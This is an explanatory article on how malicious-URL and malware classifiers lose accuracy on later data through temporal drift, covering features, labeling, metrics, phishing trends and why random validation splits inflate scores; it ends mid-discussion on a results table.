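# Temporal distribution shift in malicious URL and malware classifiers: why validation scores stay high while performance on later years falls

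## How classifiers of malicious URLs and files are trained and scored

A malicious-URL classifier takes a web address, sometimes along with the page behind it, and returns a score for how likely the address is to lead to fraud or harmful software. A malware classifier scores how likely a file is to be harmful. Researchers train both on large collections of past examples and hold some examples back, as a validation set, to check the result. Validation scores are usually very high, but many of these classifiers do worse on data collected months later. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) treats this decline as normal for malware detectors. In its test of a standard Windows detector, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year.

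The older defence is the blocklist, a list of addresses already reported as malicious. *From Past to Present*, a survey by Tian, Yu and colleagues (2025), reports that blocklists raise few false alarms but miss any new address. Classifiers are meant to fill that gap, so their value depends on how well they perform on addresses and files created after training.

### From an address to numbers

The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (2005), which writes the internet's technical standards, divides an address into a scheme, an authority, a path, a query and a fragment. The authority is mostly the host name, and a host name makes most sense from right to left: a top-level domain such as "com", then the name that somebody registered under it, then any subdomains that the owner put in front. Take this invented address:

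`https://secure-login.example.com/bank/verify2.php?id=4821`

The URL does not belong to a bank, since *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) lists example.com among the names reserved for examples. It has no fragment, which would follow a # sign.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Scheme | https |
| Subdomain | secure-login |
| Domain | example.com |
| Top-level domain | com |
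| Path | /bank/verify2.php |
| Query | id=4821 |

No formula finds where the registered domain begins for every registry. People register names at the second level under "com" but at the third level under the British "co.uk". Software therefore relies on the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla volunteers maintain by hand. The boundary matters because the owner of a domain can write anything in the subdomain and the path. A phisher, someone who builds a fake login page to steal passwords, can put a bank's name there for free.

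The example URL can be turned into numbers for a classifier in several ways. It can be treated as a sequence of 57 characters, or split at every punctuation mark except the hyphen and the underscore into nine words: https, secure-login, example, com, bank, verify2, php, id and 4821. It can also be described by counts, such as one subdomain, one hyphen, five digits and one directory in the path. *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification* (Schvartzman, Sarussi and colleagues, 2025) uses counts of this sort but removes the query first, so the example would end at "php". It also computes the entropy of the characters, −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the fraction of the string made up of the character c. A string of one repeated letter has entropy 0. With base-2 logarithms, the seven letters of "example" have entropy 2.52, and seven different letters would have 2.81. Names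 that a program generates at random tend to have high entropy.

### Models for addresses and pages

The oldest approach feeds hand-made features to a simple statistical model, such as a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. Most of the features correspond to distinct words in the training data, and each is 1 if the URL contains that word and 0 if not. *URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018) reports 5.5 million distinct words in 5 million URLs. In a sample of one million URLs, about 90% of the words occurred exactly once. A word absent from the training data contributes nothing when it appears later, and Le and colleagues describe such models as a kind of fuzzy blacklist.

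Their own model is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the address. Each of 96 possible symbols gets a vector of 32 numbers, which training adjusts. The model cuts or pads every address to 200 characters (the example would get 143 blanks). It then runs detectors over each stretch of three, four, five or six characters, with 256 detectors for each length, and keeps the strongest responses. A second branch does the same with words, building each word's vector partly from its letters so that even a new word gets a usable vector.

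*URLTran* (Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on URLs. It splits words into pieces, so "bankofamerica" becomes "bank", "of", "ame" and "rica" and shares its first piece with "bankofcanada", whereas a whole-word model would treat the two as unrelated. But URLTran is slow. Schvartzman and colleagues estimate that a typical page triggers 50 requests and that most users do not notice a delay of under half a second, which leaves about 10 milliseconds per URL. On a desktop processor, URLTran took 42 milliseconds and URLNet took 0.33.

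Other models use the page's HTML as well as its address. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) tested four: a linear classifier, a small neural network, a pre-trained text model trained further on phishing data, and a large language model that was only prompted for a rating. The further-trained text model did best overall. HTML holds much more evidence than a 57-character address, but someone has to fetch it while the page is still up, and phishing pages often vanish quickly or show harmless content to visitors that look like scanners.

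### What a malware classifier works from

For files, the evidence that is easiest to collect is static, meaning that a program can extract it without running the file. EMBER, a series of public datasets, established the usual list for Windows programs, which covers header fields, imported system functions, the frequency of each byte value, and text strings. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) added details of the digital signature and 88 warnings about malformed headers, bringing the list to 2,568 numbers per file. For Android apps, the permissions an app requests, such as access to contacts or text messages, serve a similar purpose.

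Static features are vulnerable to packing, in which malware authors compress or encrypt their code so that its bytes change but its behaviour doesn't. The alternative is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and record what it does. The sandbox in *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) logs processes, changes to files and the Windows registry, calls to system functions, and network traffic. Saul and colleagues argue that malware authors find it much harder to change behaviour than bytes, since the malware still has to do its harm. But a sandbox run can take five minutes or more, and most of the malware that their behaviour rules missed had nearly empty reports. Some of those files had crashed. Another cause is evasion, in which malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive.

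### Labels, dates and splits

Classifiers are trained and scored on examples labeled malicious or benign. Most researchers base the labels on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file or URL with 60 or more security vendors and reports each verdict. The vendors rarely all agree, so each research team needs a rule for turning the verdicts into a label. Le and colleagues labeled a URL benign if none of 64 blocklists contained it and malicious if five or more did, and they discarded the rest. Joyce and colleagues also required five detections for a malicious file, from products with no known business or data-sharing ties to one another, and no detections for a benign file.

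Schvartzman and colleagues found that a majority vote would label every address benign, because most vendors return "clean" or "unrated" by default. They scored each vendor on how often it flags clear-cut cases and how many addresses it covers. A malicious label requires matching verdicts from at least two high-quality vendors and a total score above 2.5. No vendor can score more than 1, so in practice it takes three vendors. Rules like these reduce labeling errors, but when they discard ambiguous samples, they also make the test easier than live traffic.

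Maneriker and colleagues used phishing URLs that analysts had confirmed by hand. Dalton and colleagues took phishing URLs from reporting feeds such as PhishTank. They took benign pages from the browsing records of over six million users of a security product and from search results for the brands that phishers imitate most.

A URL or file is usually dated by the day it first reached VirusTotal, known as its first-seen date. This date is approximate because the item may have existed for some time before anyone submitted it. Schvartzman and colleagues excluded every URL first seen in the two months before they collected their data, because vendors need weeks or months to agree on a new threat, a delay known as label maturation.

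Once the data is labeled and dated, researchers divide it into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as the size of the model and the score above which it raises an alarm. They should use the test set only once, at the end. A random split assigns items to these sets without regard to date. Dalton and colleagues found that most of the public phishing datasets that came with a ready-made split used a random one. A time split trains on items first seen before a cut-off date and tests on later ones.

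The main URL models were tested on later data than they were trained on, but how much later varies a lot. Le and colleagues collected all their URLs in May and June 2017, trained on a sample of the earliest 60% and tested on a sample of the rest. Maneriker and colleagues had six weeks of data from the summer of 2019 and used four for training, one for validation and one for testing. Neither dataset covers enough time to show a change that takes a year. Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the next 12. Schvartzman and colleagues set the training cut-off at September 2022 and scored each later month separately.

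### The scores

A classifier's output is a number, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. Saul and colleagues asked Gemini, Google's large language model, to judge 1,000 sandbox reports, half of them from malware. Their percentages come to these counts (the 19 misses include three reports on which the model returned an error):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 481 | 19 | 500 |
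| Benign | 44 | 456 | 500 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that the classifier flags, here 481 of 500, or 96.2%. The false negative rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, here 44 of 500, or 8.8%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 481 of 525, or 91.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R), here 0.94.

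Those last two figures depend on the base rate, the share of malicious items in the data, which was 50% in this test. If it were 1%, the same model would catch 96 of the 100 malicious files in a set of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 871 of the 9,900 benign ones. Precision would fall to 10% and F1 to 0.18, while recall and FPR would stay the same. Dalton and colleagues measured this effect with their best model. At 90% recall, precision was 97% when 24% of pages were phishing and 9% when 0.05% were. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance in live use, and F1 scores from months with different base rates are not comparable.

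Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse measure. In the test set of Maneriker and colleagues, 8,742 of 1,784,155 addresses were phishing, so a program that called everything benign would have scored 99.51%. URLNet, which they retrained on their data, scored 99.45%. Yet with a threshold that allowed an FPR of 0.01%, URLNet caught 71% of the phishing addresses and URLTran caught 87%. The threshold has to be that strict because only about one address in 50,000 was phishing in the browsing data they started from. At that rate, even an FPR of 0.01% produces about five false alarms for each phishing address.

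AUC measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three malicious items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the malicious item scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. AUC also equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. In the *URLNet* tests, the network reached an AUC of 0.993 and the best support vector machine 0.974. AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it includes thresholds that no browser maker would use, so it can be high even when recall at a strict FPR is poor.

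### Distribution shift

Let x denote the features of an item and y its label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. A classifier's score estimates P(y=1|x), the probability that an item with features x is malicious. The data have a joint distribution P(x, y), which factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y). Distribution shift is any change in this joint distribution between periods, and the standard types differ in which factor changes.

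In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a website builder may become popular, so that its addresses go from rare to common while the same share of them remains malicious. This would not harm an ideal classifier, but *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a classifier short of the theoretical best can still do worse. Its errors on those addresses had little effect on the training loss when the addresses were rare, but the errors become frequent once the addresses are common.

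Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. For example, nearly all addresses on a free hosting service may be harmless until phishers start using it. Among the phishing pages that Dalton and colleagues collected in August 2025, many of the most common domains belonged to legitimate services that host users' pages, such as Vercel and Blogspot. A classifier trained on more examples from the old period would still learn the old relationship between features and labels.

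Prior probability shift is a change in the base rate, P(y), while the distribution of items within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is malicious are the odds before seeing x multiplied by P(x|y=1)/P(x|y=0). Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data gives a URL a 0.9 probability of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true base rate is 1%, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability falls to about 0.08. So P(y|x) also changes even though P(x|y) is constant, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. Anyone who knows the new base rate can make this correction without retraining. The ranking of items doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same.

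Real changes usually combine several types. A new malware family can alter how often certain features occur, what they signal and how much malware there is, all in the same month. Security researchers commonly call every type "concept drift". *Transcending Transcend* (2020) follows this usage, while *ADAPT* (2025) reserves "real" concept drift for changes in P(y|x) and attributes it mainly to malware authors who adapt to avoid detection. Temporal drift is a plainer name for any change over time in the data a classifier receives, whether malicious, benign or both.

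A validation score can be treated as a forecast of later performance only if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each item, past or future, is a separate draw from one unchanging P(x, y). Dalton and colleagues note that most methods of splitting a dataset assume this. Phishing violates both conditions. Attackers buy or download ready-made kits and put up many near-identical pages, which are hardly separate draws, and the mix of brands, hosts and kits changes from season to season.

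## How malicious and ordinary web addresses and pages change over the years

Phishing feeds date every report, so a few years of records show what has changed. The longest recent series, in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025), covers about 690,000 phishing domains reported between July 2021 and October 2024. Most of the records came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association that pools reports from banks, internet providers and police.

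### Brands, domain endings and hosts

The brands that phishers imitate change over time. Lim and colleagues found very few fake domains for USPS, the US postal service, in 2021 and 2022. The number rose steeply from 2023, and USPS ranked second over the whole period, with 41,691 domains, behind Facebook. Meanwhile, fake domains for Microsoft and Ozon, a Russian online shop, became rarer.

Top-level domains moved even faster. The counts below cover domains that attackers registered themselves, as opposed to sites they hacked.

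| Top-level domain | 2021 (from mid-July) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 19,359 | 53,795 | 42,376 | 26,949 |
| .top | 2,735 | 12,792 | 19,519 | 18,968 |
| .shop | 764 | 2,790 | 5,905 | 11,081 |
| .cn | 1,639 | 9,234 | 2,045 | 7,060 |
| .tk | 779 | 10,931 | 1,802 | 52 |
| .ml | 726 | 8,868 | 526 | 5 |

Use of .tk and .ml collapsed because Freenom, the company that gave away names under both, stopped doing so in early 2023. A .shop name cost about a dollar, and registrations there rose from roughly 140 a month in 2021 to 1,100 a month in 2024. Lim and colleagues also suggest that phishers moved to .cn once Freenom stopped, but their own counts fit that poorly, since .cn peaked in 2022 while the free names were still available.

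*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examines 1.52 million domains that first reached VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five vendors flagged. Among the domains that attackers had registered, .com held 31%, almost exactly its share in the older phishing data. But .cc, which was not in the older top ten, ranked third with 5.2%. The newer sample covers every kind of malicious domain, not just phishing, so I would trust the direction of the change more than its size.

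Their brand counts also call for some caution. WhatsApp leads with 19,511 domains, which is plausible. Logitech is second with 5,900, but the search matched the string "logi", which also appears in every name containing "login".

Dalton and colleagues found that many phishing pages now sit on legitimate services such as Vercel and Blogspot. Counts of registered domains mostly miss this, because a single platform can carry any number of fake pages on its subdomains. Lim and colleagues also removed about a thousand popular domains, including hosting platforms, before their main analysis. Mashood and Nabeel found that 43% of attacker-registered domains resolved to the network of Cloudflare, whose servers stand in front of a website and mask its real location. Millions of harmless sites use the same services, so the registered domain or the server's address is much less useful to a classifier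 than it would be if the phisher had rented an obscure server.

### The words in phishing addresses

Few studies have directly counted how often particular words occur in phishing URLs in different years. Fernando and Arachchilage (2020) did so in *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself*. They compared a 2007 study by Garera and colleagues, which covered 1,245 phishing addresses from Google's blacklist, with 10,078 addresses that they downloaded in May 2019 from PhishTank, where volunteers report and verify phishing sites. About four fifths of the newer addresses dated from 2018 or 2019.

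| Word in the address | 2007 sample | 2019 sample |
|---|---|---|
| signin | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| login | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| webscr | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| ebayisapi | 13.9% | 0.02% |
| secure | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| account | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The strings "webscr" and "ebayisapi" came from the real addresses of PayPal and eBay at the time, and phishers copied them. By 2019 "ebayisapi" survived in two addresses out of 10,078. Newly common words included "content", "include" and "admin", all of which occur in the standard folder names of WordPress, so they probably point to phishing pages planted on hacked blogs. Raw IP addresses in place of a host name fell from 63.6% of phishing URLs to 1%. (The paper's conclusion gives the older figure as 33.3%, which still leaves a steep fall.)

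Part of the gap may come from differences in the kinds of phishing that Google and PhishTank's volunteers collect. The share of addresses that begin with "https" avoids this problem because all the yearly figures come from PhishTank. It rose from 1.3% in 2015 to 14.6% in 2017 and 37.9% in 2018, so a rule that treated "https" as a mark of safety would have missed a much larger share of phishing in 2018 than in 2015. Android malware changes in a similar way, and *Fast & Furious* (2022) lists system calls and other terms that entered and left its vocabulary over time.

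### Kits and page templates

A phishing kit is a complete fake website, ready to upload. Pages from one kit share code even when they imitate different brands, so defenders can write rules that recognise the kit. In *A Longitudinal Validation of Cluster-Based Phishing Analysis*, Matsugaya, Shimamura and Hashimoto (2026) measured how long such rules keep working for phishing aimed at Japan.

The researchers sorted phishing pages into clusters with similar code, servers and behaviour, and wrote rules for each cluster in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. Each rule lists pieces of code found across the cluster but not on the genuine site, such as odd file names, function names or leftover debugging messages, and normally flags a page when at least four of them match. The team froze the 2023 rules, kept updating a second copy during daily work in 2024, and compared the two sets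 on 100,594 domains from 2024 that the updated rules could place in a cluster.

| Outcome for the frozen 2023 rules | Share of domains |
|---|---|
| Same cluster as the updated rules | 60.6% |
| Rule degradation: known cluster, but the old rule no longer matches | 18.0% |
| New cluster that no 2023 rule describes | 18.3% |
| Classification conflict: a different cluster, or several at once | 3.1% |

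A filter that only had to separate phishing from other pages would have caught about 64% of the phishing pages with the old rules, since a conflict still counts as a detection. This figure is close to a best case because the comparison excludes pages that the updated rules could not place either. Half of the losses came from old kits that had changed and half from new clusters. Some of the new clusters may have existed in 2023 but been too small to notice.

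The rules failed more suddenly than the yearly totals suggest. The frozen rules for the largest cluster, BP1, matched 87% of its domains in the second quarter, 52% in the third and none in the fourth. Those for another major cluster, CP20, fell from 86% to 7% in a single quarter. Six other clusters averaged above 90% for the year, though match rates for two of them also dropped sharply in the fourth quarter. Matsugaya and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed rule works for about six months, but one year of data from one country isn't enough to settle this. Rules of this kind break all at once when a kit's author rewrites the few strings they depend on, whereas a statistical classifier that adds up thousands of weak cues can still use the cues that remain.

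### Names that programs generate

Much malware needs to contact a server that its operator controls. Defenders would block a fixed address, so some malware runs a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces a long list of candidate names. The operator only has to register one of them. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) tracks these names from 2017 to 2025 using DGArchive, a collection that Germany's Fraunhofer Institute builds by reverse-engineering the algorithms and running them.

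Their dataset had 58 families of algorithms in 2017 and 148 by 2024. Of the 90 additions, 67 came in 2024, which may reflect how the archive grew as much as what malware authors did. The change in the style of the names is easier to interpret. Many generators produce strings of random letters, but some newer ones produce names that a person could pronounce, such as "vutotoid". The characters in "vutotoid" have an entropy of 2.5 bits, against 2.75 for "facebook", so an entropy feature would rank the generated name as more ordinary. Another family, Gazavat, makes hyphenated names such as "elanat-amys", which the team's model learned to represent similarly to real ones such as "qinza-nagano".

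### Ordinary websites change too

Benign training data usually comes from lists of popular sites, which change quickly. Lee and colleagues cite a yearly replacement rate of about 33% for a list of the top million domains. Their own benign set, which combines the Alexa and Tranco rankings, reached 49.4 million distinct domains over nine years.

That total overstates the change in ordinary names because it partly reflects how the list was compiled. It grew by 5.5 million in 2022 but by only 0.8 million in 2023, after Alexa's ranking had closed, and the web had not stopped producing new names. Tranco averages several rankings to keep its list stable, whereas Alexa's lower ranks changed a lot. McGahagan (2020), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Feature-Based Malicious Website Detection*, took a snapshot of the Alexa top million every week for twelve weeks in early 2020. Only 364,106 sites were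 in both of the first two snapshots, and 106,766 were in all twelve. The rate of churn therefore depends heavily on the list, and one week of one list gives a classifier only a small sample of ordinary names.

Sites that stay on the list change as well. McGahagan recorded the address, HTML, scripts and server headers of those 106,766 sites each week, then tested whether the distribution of each feature had shifted between any two weeks. The longer the gap, the more features had shifted, and the shifted features accounted for more than a third of the weight in the detection model. Some of this change comes from the modernisation of the web. Dalton and colleagues cite new standards and programming frameworks as one reason old phishing datasets no longer resemble the current web.

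New kinds of benign names cause false alarms. Lee and colleagues' model flagged "hexieshaanxi", a legitimate name in romanised Chinese, and "jgpnis", the initials of a Serbian city's bus service. Both differ from the English-centred names that dominate the model's training data and resemble the output of some domain-name generators.

Because both classes change, the distance between them can shrink. Lee and colleagues trained a network on domains from 2017–2019, then used a sample of 25,000 domains to measure the distance between the centres of the two classes in the network's internal values. It was 86.5 in 2017–2019, 79.2 in 2020–2022 and 76.8 in 2023–2025. They interpret this as convergence, and the generators that produce pronounceable names support that interpretation. But a network separates its training data better than later data, so the first distance would probably be the largest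 even if the names had not grown more alike. The distances also seem to come from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture of the internal values that preserves distances between far-apart groups poorly. For both reasons, the misclassified names are better evidence of convergence than the distances.

### How a changed vocabulary reaches the model

Suppose a simple word-level model was trained on 2022 phishing data. It splits an address into words, adds the weights of the distinct words in its vocabulary, and subtracts 2.0. The result, s, gives a phishing probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are 1.0 for "paypal", 1.2 for "signin", 1.5 for "login" and 2.0 for "tk". These numbers and the addresses below are invented.

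A typical fake of that year, `paypal-signin.tk/login`, scores 1.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 3.7, a probability of 0.98. Two years later the model receives `parcel-redelivery.shop/login`. The words "parcel", "redelivery" and "shop" were not in its training data, so they add nothing to the score. Only "login" does, which gives 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, a probability of 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the model does not flag the page.

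Neural word-level models often replace every unseen word with a single "unknown" symbol that has its own learned weights. The model can then process the address, but the information in the unseen words is still lost. The parcel scam's address and a genuine shop's address, `garden-furniture.shop/login`, would both become "unknown unknown unknown login".

A character-level model avoids the problem of unknown words because it splits the address into short overlapping pieces. For example, it might learn weights of 0.9 for "pay", 1.8 for ".tk", 0.7 for "log" and 0.8 for "gin". If "del" and "sho" appeared mostly in the names of real delivery firms and shops in 2022, their weights might be −0.4 and −0.6. With the same handicap of 2.0, the two addresses then score as follows.

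| Address | Word-level model | Character-level model |
|---|---|---|
| `paypal-signin.tk/login` | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| `parcel-redelivery.shop/login` | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The character-level model does worse on the new address here. It uses every piece of the address, but it scores "sho" based on data from before phishers began using .shop. In other cases, overlap with familiar pieces helps. For `paypol-login.shop`, the character-level model would still match "pay" and return 0.45, while the word-level model would match only "login" and stay at 0.38. Models that split words into larger fragments, such as URLTran, fall between the two and can fail in either way.

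Words that once helped identify malicious addresses can also become common in ordinary ones. Suppose a library moves its catalogue behind a sign-in page at `town-library.org/signin/login`. The word-level model gives the address a score of 1.2 + 1.5 − 2.0 = 0.7, or a 0.67 probability of being malicious, and blocks it. If many ordinary sites did the same, the right weights for "signin" and "login" would be close to zero, but the model would keep the old ones until someone retrained it.

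Most distinct words in URLs are rare, so a classifier encounters unseen words even within a single short period. Over the years, its performance also falls because frequent words that provided much of its evidence, such as "tk" and "webscr", disappear or become associated with the opposite class.

### A cue that stopped working

A well-documented case of a cue losing its value comes from npm, the JavaScript package registry. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detection tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign packages and broke down the results for the malicious packages by publication year.

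Early attackers often encoded their code to hide it. Encoded text looks random, so it has high entropy, and machine-learning tools of the time learned to treat high entropy as a warning sign. Guo and colleagues found encoding in 19.3% of malicious packages published up to 2020, 16.6% in 2021 and 2.3% in 2024–2025. The malware also shrank, from an average of 12.5 calls to sensitive system functions per package in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023, and some packages did little more than run one command that fetched the real payload from elsewhere. SAP_DT, a decision-tree detector that uses statistical properties of the code, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 and 39% of those from 2023.

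Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence" and contrast it with concept drift, by which they mean attackers growing more sophisticated. Under the definitions used here, it is still temporal drift, because the features of malicious packages moved towards those of benign ones, changing P(y|x) for packages that look simple and clean. The causal explanation is based on trends that occurred over the same period, but it is also supported by the finding that, across the whole collection, chunks of Base64, a common encoding, were more frequent in benign packages than in malicious ones.

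SAP_DT then partly recovered in 2024–2025 without retraining, because attackers had begun abusing installation scripts, which happened to be among the tool's features. So drift can raise a detection rate by chance as well as lower it. The benign packages were all current versions of popular software, so the study could not measure whether false alarms also changed over the years.

### Evasion and ordinary turnover

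The npm data are evidence against detector evasion as a general explanation for these changes, because 80.3% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique. The registry did not scan packages before publishing them, so attackers had little reason to hide and could write short, plain code.

Some malicious pages do evade detection. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) studied the phishing classifier in the Chrome browser over three years. Chrome allowed half a second to extract a page's features, and the team confirmed that a page stuffed with extra elements could exceed the limit and escape classification. Cloaking, which shows harmless content to suspected scanners, also worked. In April 2023 the team put up harmless copies of phishing pages in groups of 35. Among groups with an ordinary login form and no cloaking, between 16 and 23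 pages per group ended up on Google's blocklist within a week, compared with one and three in the two cloaked groups.

The same experiment included 70 pages of a newer type that show no login form at first and ask the visitor to scan a QR code or click something. None were blocked. Phishers may have adopted this design to get past classifiers that look for login forms, or because QR codes had become a familiar way to sign in, but the experiment does not show which.

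The causes of the older changes are also hard to separate. Fernando and Arachchilage argue that phishers abandoned tricks that people had learned to spot, and the decline of raw IP addresses fits this explanation. The loss of "webscr" and "ebayisapi" can be explained without that motive, because a phisher who copies a brand's current address will drop the old string when the brand does. The move away from .tk followed a decision that Freenom made after reports of widespread abuse, so in that case the defenders' side acted first.

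Ordinary turnover in web addresses and pages doesn't depend on the model's weights, so some changes hurt its performance, some have no effect and a few help, as when SAP_DT recovered. An attacker who tests pages against a detector will target whichever cue it depends on most.

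## Why random validation splits miss the change

Suppose a researcher collects a year of labeled URLs, shuffles them and holds back 30% for validation. Roughly 70% of each month's URLs end up in training and 30% in validation, so the classifier has already learned from December's phishing when the researcher tests it on March's. The score measures how well the classifier handles more URLs from the same year, but anyone deploying it needs to know how it will handle next year's.

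### What the score estimates

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of datasets that change over time, describes data collected over several periods as a mixture. Let P_t be the distribution of items and labels in period t, and λ_t the share of the data that comes from that period. A random split gives the training and validation sets the same mixture, Σ λ_t P_t. If R_t is the classifier's error rate on period t, the validation error estimates Σ λ_t R_t, a weighted average over the periods already collected, which does not include the next period's error rate.

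A bigger validation set makes the error estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the next period's error. *Stacking and Voting-Based Boosting Ensembles for Robust Malicious URL Classification* (Patil, Pattewar and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.44% accuracy for its best model on the test portion of a 70:30 split of 1,043,311 URLs from the data-sharing site Kaggle. With about 313,000 test URLs, the standard error is √(0.9344 × 0.0656 / 313,000), or 0.04 percentage points, if the URLs are independent draws. Another random split would give almost the same accuracy, but that would not be evidence of how the model performs on URLs created after the collection ended.

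### Seen and new campaigns

Much of the trouble comes from campaigns, groups of attacks that share infrastructure, templates or code. Let q be the share of malicious test items that belong to campaigns with examples in the training set. The random malicious item in the definition of AUC comes from a seen campaign with probability q and from a new one with probability 1 − q, so

AUC = q × AUC(seen campaigns) + (1 − q) × AUC(new campaigns)

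Both AUCs on the right-hand side compare malicious items with the same benign ones, so the identity can explain a difference between two test sets only if the benign distribution is the same in both.

Take a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 on seen campaigns and 0.75 on new ones. Both figures are illustrative.

| Test data | q | Calculation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random validation set | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.75 | 0.978 |
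| Later data | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.75 | 0.822 |

The model has not changed between the two rows, and neither has its skill on either kind of campaign. Only q has.

A random split pushes q towards 1. In a 70:30 split, a validation URL counts as new only if the rest of its campaign is also in validation. For a campaign of k URLs, the chance is about 0.3^(k−1), which is 30% for a campaign of two, 0.8% for five and 0.002% for ten. In a time split, q depends on how many campaigns continue past the cut-off date.

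In the Japanese phishing data that Matsugaya and colleagues studied, nearly a fifth of the 2024 domains belonged to new clusters, which would put q at about 0.8. But about as many belonged to old clusters that had changed. A classifier's AUC on "seen" campaigns can therefore fall too, and the real loss can be larger than the change in q alone would cause.

### Near-duplicates on both sides

A phishing kit that gives each victim a different link might produce `parcel.example/8f3a/login` and `parcel.example/91bc/login`. Removing exact duplicates leaves both in the dataset, and a random split will often put one in training and the other in validation. Le and colleagues deleted duplicate URLs and let no domain supply more than 5% of their data, but neither step limits a campaign that uses a new domain every day.

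*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) measures this leakage in ten datasets that turn a program's bytes into an image, from which a model usually has to name the malware family. Dataset builders normally remove duplicates by file hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. In MalNet-Tiny, a set of Android apps, that step removes nothing, yet 14.9% of the test images are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images. Two apps can have identical code but different signing certificates, which gives them different hashes and the same image. In MaleVis, a Windows set, 50.6% of test images had an exact or near copy in training.

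When Larson and Leach removed duplicates by image content, accuracy on MalNet-Tiny fell by 8.44 points. The smaller training set did not cause the drop, because padding a training set with more copies of its own images did not raise accuracy. On Malimg, an older benchmark, accuracy fell by less than one point, even though a third of the test images had near copies.

In another dataset, MOTIF, the share of near-duplicates depended on how the files were represented as well as on the files themselves. When the files were converted to images, 19.7% of samples were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered performance by 10.5 points. Only 2.2% were near-duplicates when the files were represented as lists of static features, and removing those did not lower performance. Splitting the images by date left 2.3% of test images with near-duplicates in the training set, compared with 17–18% under a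 random split. Accuracy was 20.6% with the date split and 45.4% with the random split. This gap reflects both the missing duplicates and real change in the malware.

Berlin, Slater and Saxe (2015), in *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs*, had noticed the same problem in records of what programs do. Files with different hashes sometimes produced almost identical logs, which they called "twinning". They trained one model and tested it on malware compiled at least one year, then at least two years, after its training malware. Detection fell by around 8% for each additional year. Because the training set stayed the same, a shortage of training data cannot explain the decline. A drop in the number of twins among the newer files might explain part of it.

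### Training on what comes later

Even if every near copy were removed, a random split would still ignore the order of the data and let a classifier train on information that nobody would have had at the time. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) call this temporal snooping in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They list it beside test snooping, which means using the test set before the final evaluation, and selective snooping, which means cleaning the data with statistics from the whole collection. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten pitfalls they describe in every one.

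The word-level model of 2022 missed `parcel-redelivery.shop/login` because it had no weights for "parcel" or "redelivery". If parcel scams begin in October and a random split puts 70% of that month's scams into training, the model learns weights for both words and flags October's validation URLs, even those from an unrelated kit with a different layout. A model trained in September would have had no such weights. Information from later months can also leak in before training starts. Arp and colleagues found that researchers commonly calculate tf-idf scores over the entire dataset. These scores depend on how often a word occurs in an item and how rare it is elsewhere, so October's words affect the features of URLs from March.

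Tsai, Liow and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models*, measured how quickly such words go out of date. They calculated how each token's occurrences divide between the malicious and benign classes, and found far more tokens that occur in only one class in URL datasets than in a set of film reviews. A network can score very well by memorising these tokens, and Tsai and colleagues compare the result to a blacklist. However, none of the five most class-specific tokens of 2015–2017, which included "poefh3dpzd" and "hopefellowshipme", was in the top five for 2018.

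The training set for three networks consisted of URLs that VirusTotal received between 2013 and 2017. The validation set came from the same years, and the test set came from 2018 and 2019.

| Network | Validation AUC | Later test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| URLNet | 0.982 | 0.693 |
| MalConv | 0.978 | 0.641 |
| LSTM | 0.983 | 0.616 |

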